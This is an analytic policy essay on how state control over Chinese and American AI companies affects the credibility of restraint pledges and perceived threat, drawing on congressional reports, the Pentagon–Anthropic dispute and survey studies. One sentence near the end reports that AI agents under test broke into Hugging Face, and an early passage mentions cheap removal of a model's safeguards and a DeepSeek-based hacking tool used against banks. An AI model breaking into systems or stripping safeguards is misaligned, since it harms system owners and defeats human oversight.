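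*Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee, concerns American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The committees' Republican chairmen, who released the report on November 20, wrote that the developers of such models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Their examples make it hard to picture Beijing conscripting the developers, though. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. Beijing could not get Airbnb's customer records through Alibaba. Any influence it has over these copies would have entered during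 training, and the chairmen argue that a model carries its developers' priorities and assumptions.

Their evidence of danger from private actors is stronger. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, which requires no help from DeepSeek or Beijing.

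Here more state control could make Americans safer, since a government that stopped Zhipu from publishing its next model would reduce the danger. The chairmen mention that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, but they present this as another threat, because American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models would find them expensive to replace. Their objections to releasing the models and to restricting them both have some basis, since an attacker could use a released model to rob a bank, and a restriction could hurt a startup that built its product on Qwen. But if China promised to stop releasing dangerous models, it would be promising to do what the chairmen fear.

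The companies' reasons for publishing their weights also matter. The chairmen call the releases a deliberate state strategy and point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies likewise attributes the low prices to "state policy and capital". If they are right, the releases are government policy, and tighter control by Beijing would not stop them. If the companies publish mainly to win customers they could not otherwise reach, Beijing could end the practice with an order. The subsidies are consistent with either explanation, since a state can also support a commercial strategy.

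In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The companies had spread millions of requests over many accounts to avoid detection. The agencies thought the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* summarizes the accusation as one of distillation that China's leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. Mahmood had gone further in testimony to the Select Committee in April, describing an illicit "state-backed campaign".

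According to the agencies, the companies take what they can and Beijing lets them. This implies that the agencies expect little restraint from the companies themselves. It also casts some doubt on Beijing's good faith, though tolerating a practice that hurts a rival is weaker evidence of bad faith than breaking a promise to stop it. The agencies add that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. If so, the Chinese companies would also slow down if American companies stopped advancing the frontier, because they would have nothing newer to copy. This would make a Chinese promise not to go beyond that frontier somewhat more credible, regardless of Beijing's control over the companies or its sincerity.

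### The sale of Manus and the controls on staff and capital

In 2026 Beijing showed that it could restrain an AI company that had already left China. Manus, which makes an AI agent that can carry out multistep tasks, grew out of companies registered in Beijing and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that no Chinese owners would remain. On April 27, 2026, China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw. The commission gave no reason, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had complied with the law. By the time of the order, most of Manus's employees worked in Singapore, and its website described it as part of Meta.

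Beijing's order forbidding the sale of Manus to Meta is evidence that a company cannot escape Beijing's control by moving abroad. That control is incomplete, though, because Manus had already relocated and sold itself before the order came. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, interpreted the order as a sign that China regards AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". An American official will readily infer from that phrase that a government willing to keep a company's engineers from Meta may also conscript them for its army. But Su also compared the order to American export controls and investment curbs, and few people infer from those that Washington can force Nvidia's engineers to work for it.

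The model from the previous section shows how much the perceived threat depends on this inference. Suppose an American puts Beijing's power to restrain companies at 0.6 and its power to conscript them at 0.5, and holds the beliefs used earlier (good faith 0.7, companies' own restraint 0.2, hostile use 0.4, private danger 0.1). Credibility is then 0.50 and threat 0.24. After the Manus order, she raises her estimate of the power to restrain to 0.8, and credibility rises to 0.60. If she leaves her estimate of the power to conscript unchanged, the threat falls slightly, to 0.22. If she raises that estimate by the same amount, to 0.7, the threat rises to 0.30. The order can therefore lower or raise the threat she perceives, depending on her estimate of the power to conscript, about which the order offers little evidence.

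Two other Chinese measures from 2026 are more directly relevant to conscription. Beijing required some AI researchers to seek approval before traveling abroad and some AI companies to seek approval before taking American capital. Both are formally restraints, like an export license, but they also make it harder to refuse government requests, whatever officials intended. The Cairo Review identified the loss of good researchers as one of the main limits on Beijing's ability to commandeer a laboratory, and researchers who need permission to travel cannot leave as easily. A company that cannot freely take American money depends more on Chinese investors, many of which are state funds.

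All three acts also kept something valuable in China. They show that Beijing can override a private company's wishes when it gains by doing so. A halt that went against Beijing's own interests, such as stopping DeepSeek from training a model that would take the lead, would be much better evidence of good faith. It might also alarm American officials less, since Beijing would not have the leading model they fear.

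### Whether Beijing could enforce a deal, and whether it would

The main reason to think that Beijing could enforce a limit on Chinese AI companies comes from the officials who fear those companies most. CNAS wrote that the party-state "does not tolerate independent power centers". If so, no Chinese laboratory could refuse to comply or persuade a court to suspend the limit, as an American one might. If DeepSeek's dependence on state approval is strong enough to shape what its chatbot says, it should be strong enough to end a training run. Anyone who accepts the argument that Beijing could use these companies for hostile ends should at least accept that it has the power to restrain them.

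These officials and analysts treat Beijing's control purely as a danger and do not count it in favor of a deal. CNAS's six recommendations concern testing, security alerts and coordination with allies. The chairmen want to build American open-weight models, track where Chinese ones are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and work with allies. Washington could do all of this without asking Beijing for anything. The reports leave out diplomacy, which is unsurprising because they are about defending Americans from Chinese AI.

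The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* the week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. The paper advises Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but accept no binding limits. It relies on two precedents. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934, and the remaining members found that they had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognized. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union joined while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The institute argues that AI is open to both kinds of failure, because nobody can measure a model's capability by counting its parameters, and a research program that violates a treaty looks the same as one that honors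 it.

The naval precedent is the weaker of the two. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the other navies had two years' warning before the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Inspectors could also count battleships, so the treaty is a poor guide to hidden cheating. The Soviet program matches the fear much better, and it shows an effect of control that the institute does not discuss. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and Western governments learned its scale only after one of its laboratory directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A government that can stop scientists from traveling and talking is better placed to cheat without getting caught, so control can make its promises less credible. The travel approvals of 2026 raise this concern.

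The institute never mentions Beijing's control of its companies. Its argument would be the same if every Chinese laboratory obeyed every order, because its concern is that Beijing would not give the right orders and that Washington would not find out. A reader who accepts this, and who thinks Beijing is no more likely to hold back than its companies, resembles the rival in the model who expects bad faith. For that reader, state control increases the threat without making pledges more credible, so there is no dilemma.

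A slightly more trusting reader, who gives Beijing a 30 percent chance of keeping a pledge and Chinese companies 20 percent, does face a trade-off between credibility and threat, but a lopsided one. Raising perceived control from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts credibility only from 0.23 to 0.29, about a third of the rise in threat. Many American officials probably hold views close to those of these two readers. They would gain little from learning that Beijing had firm control, and they might reasonably prefer Chinese companies to be as independent as possible.

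However, the institute's distrust depends on how well violations can be detected. If inspections made Beijing seem more trustworthy, its ability to make its companies comply would begin to matter to readers who had dismissed its promises. Verification might therefore confront these readers with the dilemma, which they do not face now, though it would also leave them better off. The institute considers such verification a distant prospect. It also sees Washington's control of American companies as a disadvantage in itself, because other countries could catch up while those companies held back.

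### If the state is mostly a minority investor

Nearly all these American judgments assume that Beijing has a high degree of control over Chinese AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that this view overstates the control, or at least oversimplifies it. They studied the state as an investor, regulator and customer of 15 private and partly state-owned companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, that the Chinese government named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The state owned an average of 6.17 percent of these companies. Their table shows no state equity in ten of the 15, and the 41.6 percent stake in the video-surveillance company Hikvision makes up almost half of the sum of all 15 stakes.

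Cheng and Lim argue that the state, as an investor, gets a voice in strategy and leaves daily business to the founders. China Mobile, which holds about 12 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, nominates a member of the committee that advises iFlytek's board on long-term plans and research priorities. As a regulator, the state works largely through local governments, which offer subsidies and tax breaks, relax enforcement in fields they want to develop, and let companies help shape the rules. As a customer, it restricts what companies may do with government data, so they often train their systems on other data. Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic".

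The finding about ownership is a better reply to LaHood than to the Department of Homeland Security, which already accepts that DeepSeek is private and bases its argument on the law. The finding is also less solid than the average suggests. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns equity in only three of the companies, but their table shows state equity in five. The table covers only parent companies, so it records zero for Tencent although a state fund holds small stakes in Tencent subsidiaries. Such "golden shares" can give the state a veto over investments and the choice of executives. Cheng and Lim also cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies, in which all but five of the founders or controllers had formal ties to the party-state.

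They suggest that one reason for the low stakes is that a company without visible state owners attracts less scrutiny from American regulators. If Beijing limits its shareholdings partly for that reason, the low stakes are weak evidence of independence. The sample also omits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now worry Washington most, and the ownership data date from December 2024, before the new approvals for travel and capital.

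Their account of regulation is harder to dismiss, and if it is right, it lowers both the perceived threat and the credibility of Beijing's pledges. Suppose American officials put Beijing's control at 0.9 and the true figure is nearer 0.5. If the original beliefs otherwise stay the same, the threat those officials see should fall from 0.37 to 0.25, and the credibility that an American who trusted Beijing would give its pledges should fall from 0.65 to 0.45. The finding would reassure people who fear Alibaba and disappoint anyone who hoped Xi could easily make Chinese companies comply with a treaty.

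It would also change what a Chinese promise involved in practice. A freeze on training above some threshold would have to bind Hangzhou, Shenzhen and other cities that now compete to subsidize AI companies, and their officials might quietly help local companies evade it. Beijing could still order a halt in a single case, as it did with Manus, but to make restraint last across the industry it would probably have to end subsidies for very large training runs or compensate companies for giving them up. Using money this way would give the state less practice in commanding companies, and foreigners could check some of it because Chinese cities and provinces publish many of their AI support programs.

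## How Chinese officials and analysts read Washington's control of American AI companies

American officials cite Article 7 as proof that no Chinese company can refuse Beijing. In 2026 Chinese commentators gained grounds for a similar argument about Washington. The Pentagon punished Anthropic that winter for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its newest models. The Pentagon was trying to conscript the company and the Commerce Department was trying to restrain it, so the episodes give Beijing unusually good evidence about Washington's power to do each.

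### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*AI Crossroads* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, entered the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, ahead of its rivals. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred the military from two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

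In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the language. The Pentagon argued that law and military policy already forbade the uses Anthropic feared, and that a private company should not hold a veto over national security decisions. Amodei refused on February 26, arguing that current models lack a soldier's judgment and could harm civilians or friendly forces. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

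Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates in its summary of the court's opinion. Washington usually reserves the label for companies from hostile countries. Axios noted in *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) that Washington had put no similar restrictions on Anthropic's Chinese rivals at the time.

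The Pentagon had relied on two different procurement rules, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking both the designation before her and Trump's order, writing that the measures appeared designed to "punish Anthropic". In August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data through it. She thought its history concerned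 hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

The Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks shortly after the ban, and by May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Each covers "lawful operational use". Google's contract reportedly contains wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but it gives Google no right to veto a lawful government decision. In June a presidential memo required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. By September the Pentagon had moved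 about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. According to Wu (吳) (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, officials confirmed to the BBC in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether, though sources said military units were still using it early that month, including in operations against Iran.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned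 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now one designation is unlawful, the other remains in force, and Anthropic is out of defense work.

### Companies that cannot refuse the state

Many Chinese commentators concluded that the state always wins a contest with a private company. TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet, wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics are destined to end up "under the wheels of power", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Wang, a program officer at the Shanghai Institute of American Studies, argued in the state magazine Beijing Review that Washington binds private innovation to state power and uses administrative pressure when ethical limits get in the way. In the same magazine, Alvarez (2026), in *The fight to control AI*, warned that governments may force private AI companies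 "to become extensions of state power".

Other writers applied the American argument about Article 7 to the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, analysts in China now ask how far anyone can trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher quoted in the paper, said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. Gao added that the term loses its moral authority once officials can define it as they like.

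The comparison is partly right. A Chinese official can see that the American military can use most of the best American models, on terms that leave the final decision to the government. But the Pentagon's methods differed from Article 7 in ways that matter for estimating state control. It had no general duty of assistance to invoke, so it publicly used its power as a customer, and the company took it to court and won one of two cases. A poster on a Taiwanese stock-market forum drew the contrast by asking whether Liang Wenfeng would dare tell the People's Liberation Army that it could use DeepSeek for some things and not others.

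The dispute also ended without Anthropic agreeing to give the Pentagon Claude without the two limits. The Pentagon could punish and replace the company, which would frighten other suppliers into agreeing, but that is not the same as commanding a company's engineers. This may not matter much. Zhang Aoran explains in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) that because the military buys from several companies at once, no single one can enforce its own usage policy, and the real limits shift to the government's contract terms and rules for classified networks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Yang (2026), for *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, that the punishment encourages the industry to put contracts ahead of constraints.

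A spokesperson for China's defense ministry said that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions risks "technological runaway", Alvarez reports. That statement is about what the American military might do with AI and implies little about how firmly Washington controls the companies that make it.

### A refusal that had reassured people

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that many in China saw the United States as a place where a safety-focused company could resist the state, and that the blacklisting badly damaged this belief. A Taiwanese writer who publishes as Future Lin wrote that America had lost a system in which the government could buy from technology companies but "cannot make unlimited demands", and a founder could start an AI safety company without fearing that the government would repurpose its technology. Future Lin counted this among the reasons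 talented people moved to America.

That independence reassured a Chinese defense planner less than it did its admirers, who were mostly thinking about careers, companies and civil liberties. Anthropic's two limits protected Americans from surveillance and everyone from fully autonomous weapons, but they did not stop the United States from spying on China. Before the dispute, the military used Claude to sort satellite and drone imagery and to help identify targets. American forces also reportedly used it, through the defense contractor Palantir, in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Even if Anthropic had won the dispute completely, its limits would still have allowed all of these uses.

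From Beijing's point of view, the clearest example of hostile use involves the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks. The agency was among the first to test Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding software flaws, and kept testing it while the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk. White House and intelligence officials pushed for a classified contract that would let the agency use Anthropic's technology to analyze intelligence and find new vulnerabilities. Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技) relayed the New York Times story to Chinese readers in *特朗普出口管制反伤自身* (2026). Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, but from what was reported, it was willing to negotiate about this work.

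Xinzhi Observatory, a column in the nationalist outlet Guancha, saw Anthropic as independent of the American state, while some other Chinese commentators treated it as a branch of the state in dispute with the rest of it. The column argued that Amodei fears highly capable AI in anyone's hands, so the company "draws red lines in both directions", against Chinese copying and against the Pentagon's demands. On this view, Anthropic's independence does China little good.

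### Disorder in Washington

Other commentary saw more confusion than strength in the affair. The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, presented it as a fight between Silicon Valley and Washington and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. TMTPost predicted that the alliance between Silicon Valley and Washington would end. Another outlet described "chaos at the heart of US tech governance".

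This reading had better support by September than in March. Early that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that Anthropic had come to its senses and settled its differences with the government. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, posted that the company's supply-chain risk designation still applied. Yang Chen (杨宸) took the exchange as a sign that the Trump administration had no common position on the company in *美商务部长称Anthropic已化解与政府分歧，五角大楼：仍将其列为供应链风险*.

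Disorder in Washington weakens its promises more than its threats. The Pentagon can buy a model and use it against a foreign network without the Commerce Department's agreement. But a pledge of restraint holds only if the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House all honor it, and in September two of them publicly disagreed about whether a quarrel was over.

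### Who can stop an American release

The Pentagon dispute may suggest that the American state gets its way, but another reading is that capital drives American AI and nobody in Washington can stop it. This idea fits Chinese political language. In late 2020 the Communist Party began campaigning against the "disorderly expansion of capital", and that November regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, days before trading was due to begin. Someone who remembers this will notice that Washington has done nothing comparable to OpenAI.

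Chinese commentary on Anthropic makes parts of the argument more often than the whole. The technology outlet 36Kr claimed that Anthropic had published its accusations of Chinese distillation as a lobbying document, timed to help it in the contract talks. Commentators quoted by the Atlantic Council argued more broadly that companies had strengthened the state's claim to control them by presenting themselves as vital to national security to win contracts and favorable rules. Several also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause training whenever a model reached a set danger threshold, and took this as a victory of state priorities over company ethics. Commercial competition explains the change at least as well, since the Pentagon was asking for fewer limits on the use of Claude and had no obvious need for faster training. In the model's terms, the change is evidence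 that companies' own restraint is weak.

The best official evidence for the second reading is the executive order Trump signed at the beginning of June 2026, which rejected licensing. It asks the main developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release. David Sacks, the president's chief AI adviser, had argued against regulation that would end up benefiting the large laboratories, and an official said Trump did not want to hurt the industry. New York and California regulate frontier developers, but the federal government set up a task force in late 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy.

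The order faced its first test within days. *突发！美国政府下令，Anthropic最先进两款AI被限* (2026), a Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) article based on Axios reporting, says the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay its latest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations. On the afternoon of June 12, it received a letter from Lutnick that put both models under export controls. The company needed a license before any foreigner could use them, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It shut off both models for all its customers that day.

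Washington failed to talk Anthropic out of the release but was able to undo it three days later. Anthropic obeyed but objected publicly, saying that the reported weakness in the safeguards was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Commerce Department lifted the controls in late June. A bulletin from Sina Finance (新浪财经) (2026) called the order puzzling because it jumped from voluntary review straight to suspension, applied to one company and came with almost no public explanation.

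Anthropic may not have had to obey. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the cited rule covers goods and technology but not online services, that a model's answers leaving the country are not an export of the model, and that the rule targets listed countries while the letter covered the whole world. Chinese readers encountered this analysis in Li Xi's Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *美国政府强制关停Anthropic Claude Fable 5* (2026). The original headline was a question, whether Amodei had stepped through the door left foot first, which is a Chinese joke about arbitrary punishment. Li wrote that American officials used to care about the law but now care about venting their anger.

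Li's account weakens the claim that Washington cannot stop its companies, although Li was making a different point. A government that can shut down a leading model in an evening with a legally doubtful letter has more power to restrain companies than its statutes appear to give it. But that power has narrow limits. Like other export controls, the letter did not restrict training. It also cut off everyone's access to Mythos, including the National Security Agency's, which the government wanted to keep.

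### Promises that have to outlast a president

Chinese negotiators also have to consider how long an American promise would last. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, including its requirement that developers report their safety tests. In 2018 he withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement, to which China was also a party. The June 2026 order rests on the president's authority alone, so the next president could cancel it or replace it with something stricter as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. A ratified treaty or a statute would be more durable, but both need votes that a president may not have.

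The published Chinese criticism of the Fable episode concerns how quickly American controls can change, even under the same president. Li Xi quotes Dean Ball, an American AI policy commentator, who complained that American AI controls lack lasting principles, fixed boundaries and transparency, and that the rules for Congolese cobalt are more orderly. The controls on Fable lasted about two weeks. If Washington enforced a pledge to Beijing through letters of this kind, it could end the pledge by issuing another letter, without an election.

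Sun's objection to military AI agreements would hold even if Washington were orderly. Like the R Street Institute, he doubts that inspectors could count AI as they count other weapons. He also says that commercial and military secrecy obstruct outside checks. He thinks the world lacks shared definitions and "minimal political trust" more than it lacks principles. He was speaking about governance among major powers in general, so his doubt applies to Beijing's promises as well.

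Washington's power to conscript AI companies may also last longer than its promises of restraint. A successor can drop a promise in a day, but models that the Pentagon has installed on classified networks stay there, and the June memo makes it harder for the companies to change or disable them.

### Home audiences and expert readers

All of this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe. The Atlantic Council warns that much of the commentary frames the dispute for readers inside China, and that Beijing gains when American governance looks chaotic and American military AI looks dangerous. Beijing Review and China Daily publish in English and also address foreigners, but they have the same incentive. Alvarez contrasts American conduct with China's official statements on military AI and never mentions the National Intelligence Law. A fairer comparison would have been between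 the two governments' conduct. TMTPost and 36Kr are commercial outlets and freer in tone, though they write under censorship and compete for attention.

Zhang's article, which first appeared in Chinese on the messaging platform WeChat, is more careful. Zhang thinks the Pentagon dispute has no simple solution. If companies keep their own limits inside classified systems, some security decisions pass to firms with no democratic mandate. If "lawful use" is the only limit, company commitments, congressional scrutiny and public oversight all weaken. Zhang names Congress, the courts and procurement rules as checks on the American military and explains the defects of each. The article also acknowledges that China relies more heavily on state planning and military-civil fusion, and that both countries face the same problems of human control. Zhang sees less unified control in Washington than the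 state magazines do.

These writers also relied on American sources, Li on Phillips-Robins and Ball, Wallstreetcn on Axios, and Phoenix on The New York Times. American critics were at least as harsh as Chinese ones. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, called the designation "a legally dubious power play". Because Americans fight over control in open court and in the press, Beijing can probably estimate Washington's control of American AI companies more accurately than Washington can estimate Beijing's control of Chinese ones. That advantage does not extend to classified networks, where, as Zhang notes, even some members of Congress struggle to find out how the military uses a model.

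### Conscripting one company and restraining five

Together, the two readings describe a government that can use its companies but cannot stop them. This was the worst position in the model, with credibility at 0.35 and threat at 0.43. Anthropic's behavior suggests the opposite, though it is only one company: Washington has more power to restrain than to conscript. Anthropic stopped within hours of being told to by the Commerce Department, despite a good legal case for refusing. When the Pentagon told it to serve without limits, it refused, sued and gave up the business.

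With several companies, a promise of restraint fails if any one of them ignores it, while a government that wants to use AI against a rival needs only one that will cooperate. Suppose each of the five main American developers would obey a limit with probability 0.8 and would let the government turn its models against a rival with probability 0.3, and each decides independently. With one such company, the beliefs used earlier would give a credibility of 0.60 and a threat of 0.14. With five, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the chance that at least one cooperates against the rival is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Credibility falls to 0.36 and threat rises to 0.40, which puts the United States close to the worst case even though no single company is near it.

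The numbers are invented, and the weakest assumption is that companies decide independently. Companies watch each other, and one that would hold back if its rivals did may race ahead once a single rival defects. The willing company also has to be good enough. The Pentagon took from March to October to replace Claude, and a former defense official told the BBC that removing an embedded system is painful because such tools are not plug and play. Still, the replacement succeeded, and the government had eight suppliers on its classified networks by May.

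The same calculation applies to China, which has at least as many frontier AI companies. But if party committees and shared approvals make DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu act together, the chance that all of them obey a limit stays close to the chance that a given one does. This would give Beijing an advantage in making promises that the United States lacks, because a limit there might have to survive five separate lawsuits.

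If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, other American companies may find it easier to refuse the Pentagon. But if that lowers each company's probability of cooperating against a rival from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance that at least one of the five cooperates falls only from 0.83 to 0.67, so the ruling would matter less to Beijing than to Anthropic. A federal limit that bound all five companies at once, and that they obeyed or fought together, would change more. If the chance that all five obeyed rose to 0.8, the credibility of an American pledge would rise from 0.36 to 0.60. The perceived threat would fall only from 0.40 to 0.35, because Washington would still need just one willing company. Beijing would then see American control much as American officials see Beijing's, as strong enough to keep a promise but still alarming. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face,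 a platform for sharing AI models, which gave Beijing some reason to want such a limit even from a government it distrusts.

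## Experiments and statistical studies on state ties, threat and trust

Officials and commentators in both countries have reasons to exaggerate the other side's control, so their statements are poor evidence of how control changes people's beliefs. An experiment can change only the amount of control in a story and compare how readers react. No published study appears to have done this for AI companies while measuring both belief in a government's pledge and fear of its companies. Researchers have studied the two separately, using mostly corporate takeovers to study fear and military alliances to study belief in pledges.

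### State ownership and opposition to Chinese companies

In *The Political Economy of Inward FDI*, Tingley, Xu and colleagues (2015) studied 569 attempts by companies based in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau to buy American firms between 1999 and 2014. They searched government press releases, congressional records and local newspapers for objections from public officials, and found them in about 10 percent of cases. Objections were 4 to 10 percentage points more likely when the Chinese state was the buyer's ultimate owner. This estimate was clearly different from zero only when they compared deals within the same year, which removes the influence of changes in US-China relations from year to year.

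State ownership mattered more when the American firm was in a security-sensitive industry, such as telecommunications. This fits the dilemma, since control is most alarming where a company could do real damage. But officials objected much less often in industries where American companies had succeeded in buying Chinese firms, which suggests that some of those who cited national security were retaliating for closed markets. The data omit deals that Chinese companies never attempted because they expected a refusal, and they end before the current AI companies existed.

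Three of the four researchers then tested the effect of government ownership in a survey experiment. In February 2015, 2,010 American adults each judged five imaginary takeovers whose details varied at random. Government ownership of the buyer raised support for blocking a deal by only 1 point. A target in an industry with a high national security risk raised it by 17 points, and a buyer from a country described as a security threat raised it by 11.

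The American public may care about the buyer's country and the industry, but not about who owns the buyer. Another possible explanation is that people already think Beijing commands every Chinese company, so they learn little from hearing that one is private. In that case, the experiment barely changed perceived control and can't show the effect of changing it. This explanation is only partial, because some of the imaginary buyers came from Japan or an unnamed democracy, where few Americans would assume that private companies take orders from the state.

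*When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an investor's nationality from that of state ownership in a 2023 survey of 2,365 German adults. Respondents chose between imaginary investors and were about 40 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese investor than an otherwise identical one from the European Union. Among respondents who had read nothing about Chinese investment beforehand, the gap between private Chinese and private European investors was 38 points, and state ownership reduced a Chinese investor's chances by about 5 points more than a European investor's. That additional reduction was within the margin of error. Among respondents who had first read facts or expert opinions about Chinese investment, it was 8 to 11 points and statistically significant, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

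Most of the penalty therefore came from nationality. *Nationality Backlash* (2026) uses its title phrase for hostility toward companies from countries that have tensions with the home country, as distinct from a general preference for domestic firms. A Chinese AI company that proved it was independent of Beijing might gain only a small part of the trust it lacks abroad.

Correcting the facts may not help much either. German respondents thought Chinese companies held 33 percent of foreign direct investment in Germany, when the true share was about 1 percent. When Kaeppel and colleagues showed some of them the real figure, those respondents became more optimistic about what Chinese investment would do for jobs and innovation, but no more willing to choose a Chinese investor. Americans who learned that the state owns an average of 6 percent of China's leading AI companies might react the same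 way, although the German correction concerned the amount of investment, not the state's control over it.

Before reading anything, 64 percent of German respondents thought Chinese investment was bad for Germany's political autonomy, and 44 percent thought it was bad for the economy. In the ifo Institute's *Foreign Direct Investment from China Is Viewed More Critically* (2019), a survey of 1,012 economists around the world, 69 percent of those in advanced economies were also concerned about Chinese government influence. Even so, people can fear Beijing's influence without distinguishing much between the companies Beijing owns and those it does not.

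Governments can also react to state plans that private companies follow. According to *Techno-nationalism and cross-border acquisitions in an age of geopolitical rivalry*, which uses data from 2010 to 2022, China's industrial program Made in China 2025 increased Chinese bids for American companies in critical technologies. The investment-screening law that Congress passed in 2018 then reduced both bids and completed deals. Some evidence also pointed to a fall in allied countries that lead in innovation and depend little on trade with China. State planning is a better analogy for AI than state ownership, because Beijing influences its AI companies largely through plans, subsidies and approvals.

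### Trust in Chinese AI products

People may say they distrust a country's companies and still use their products. RAND (2026) found that Chinese chatbots' share of global use rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The gains were largest in developing countries and countries with close political and economic ties to China. This could mean friendlier governments and publics fear Beijing's control less, but price could also explain some of the pattern, since cheap models appeal most to people with less money.

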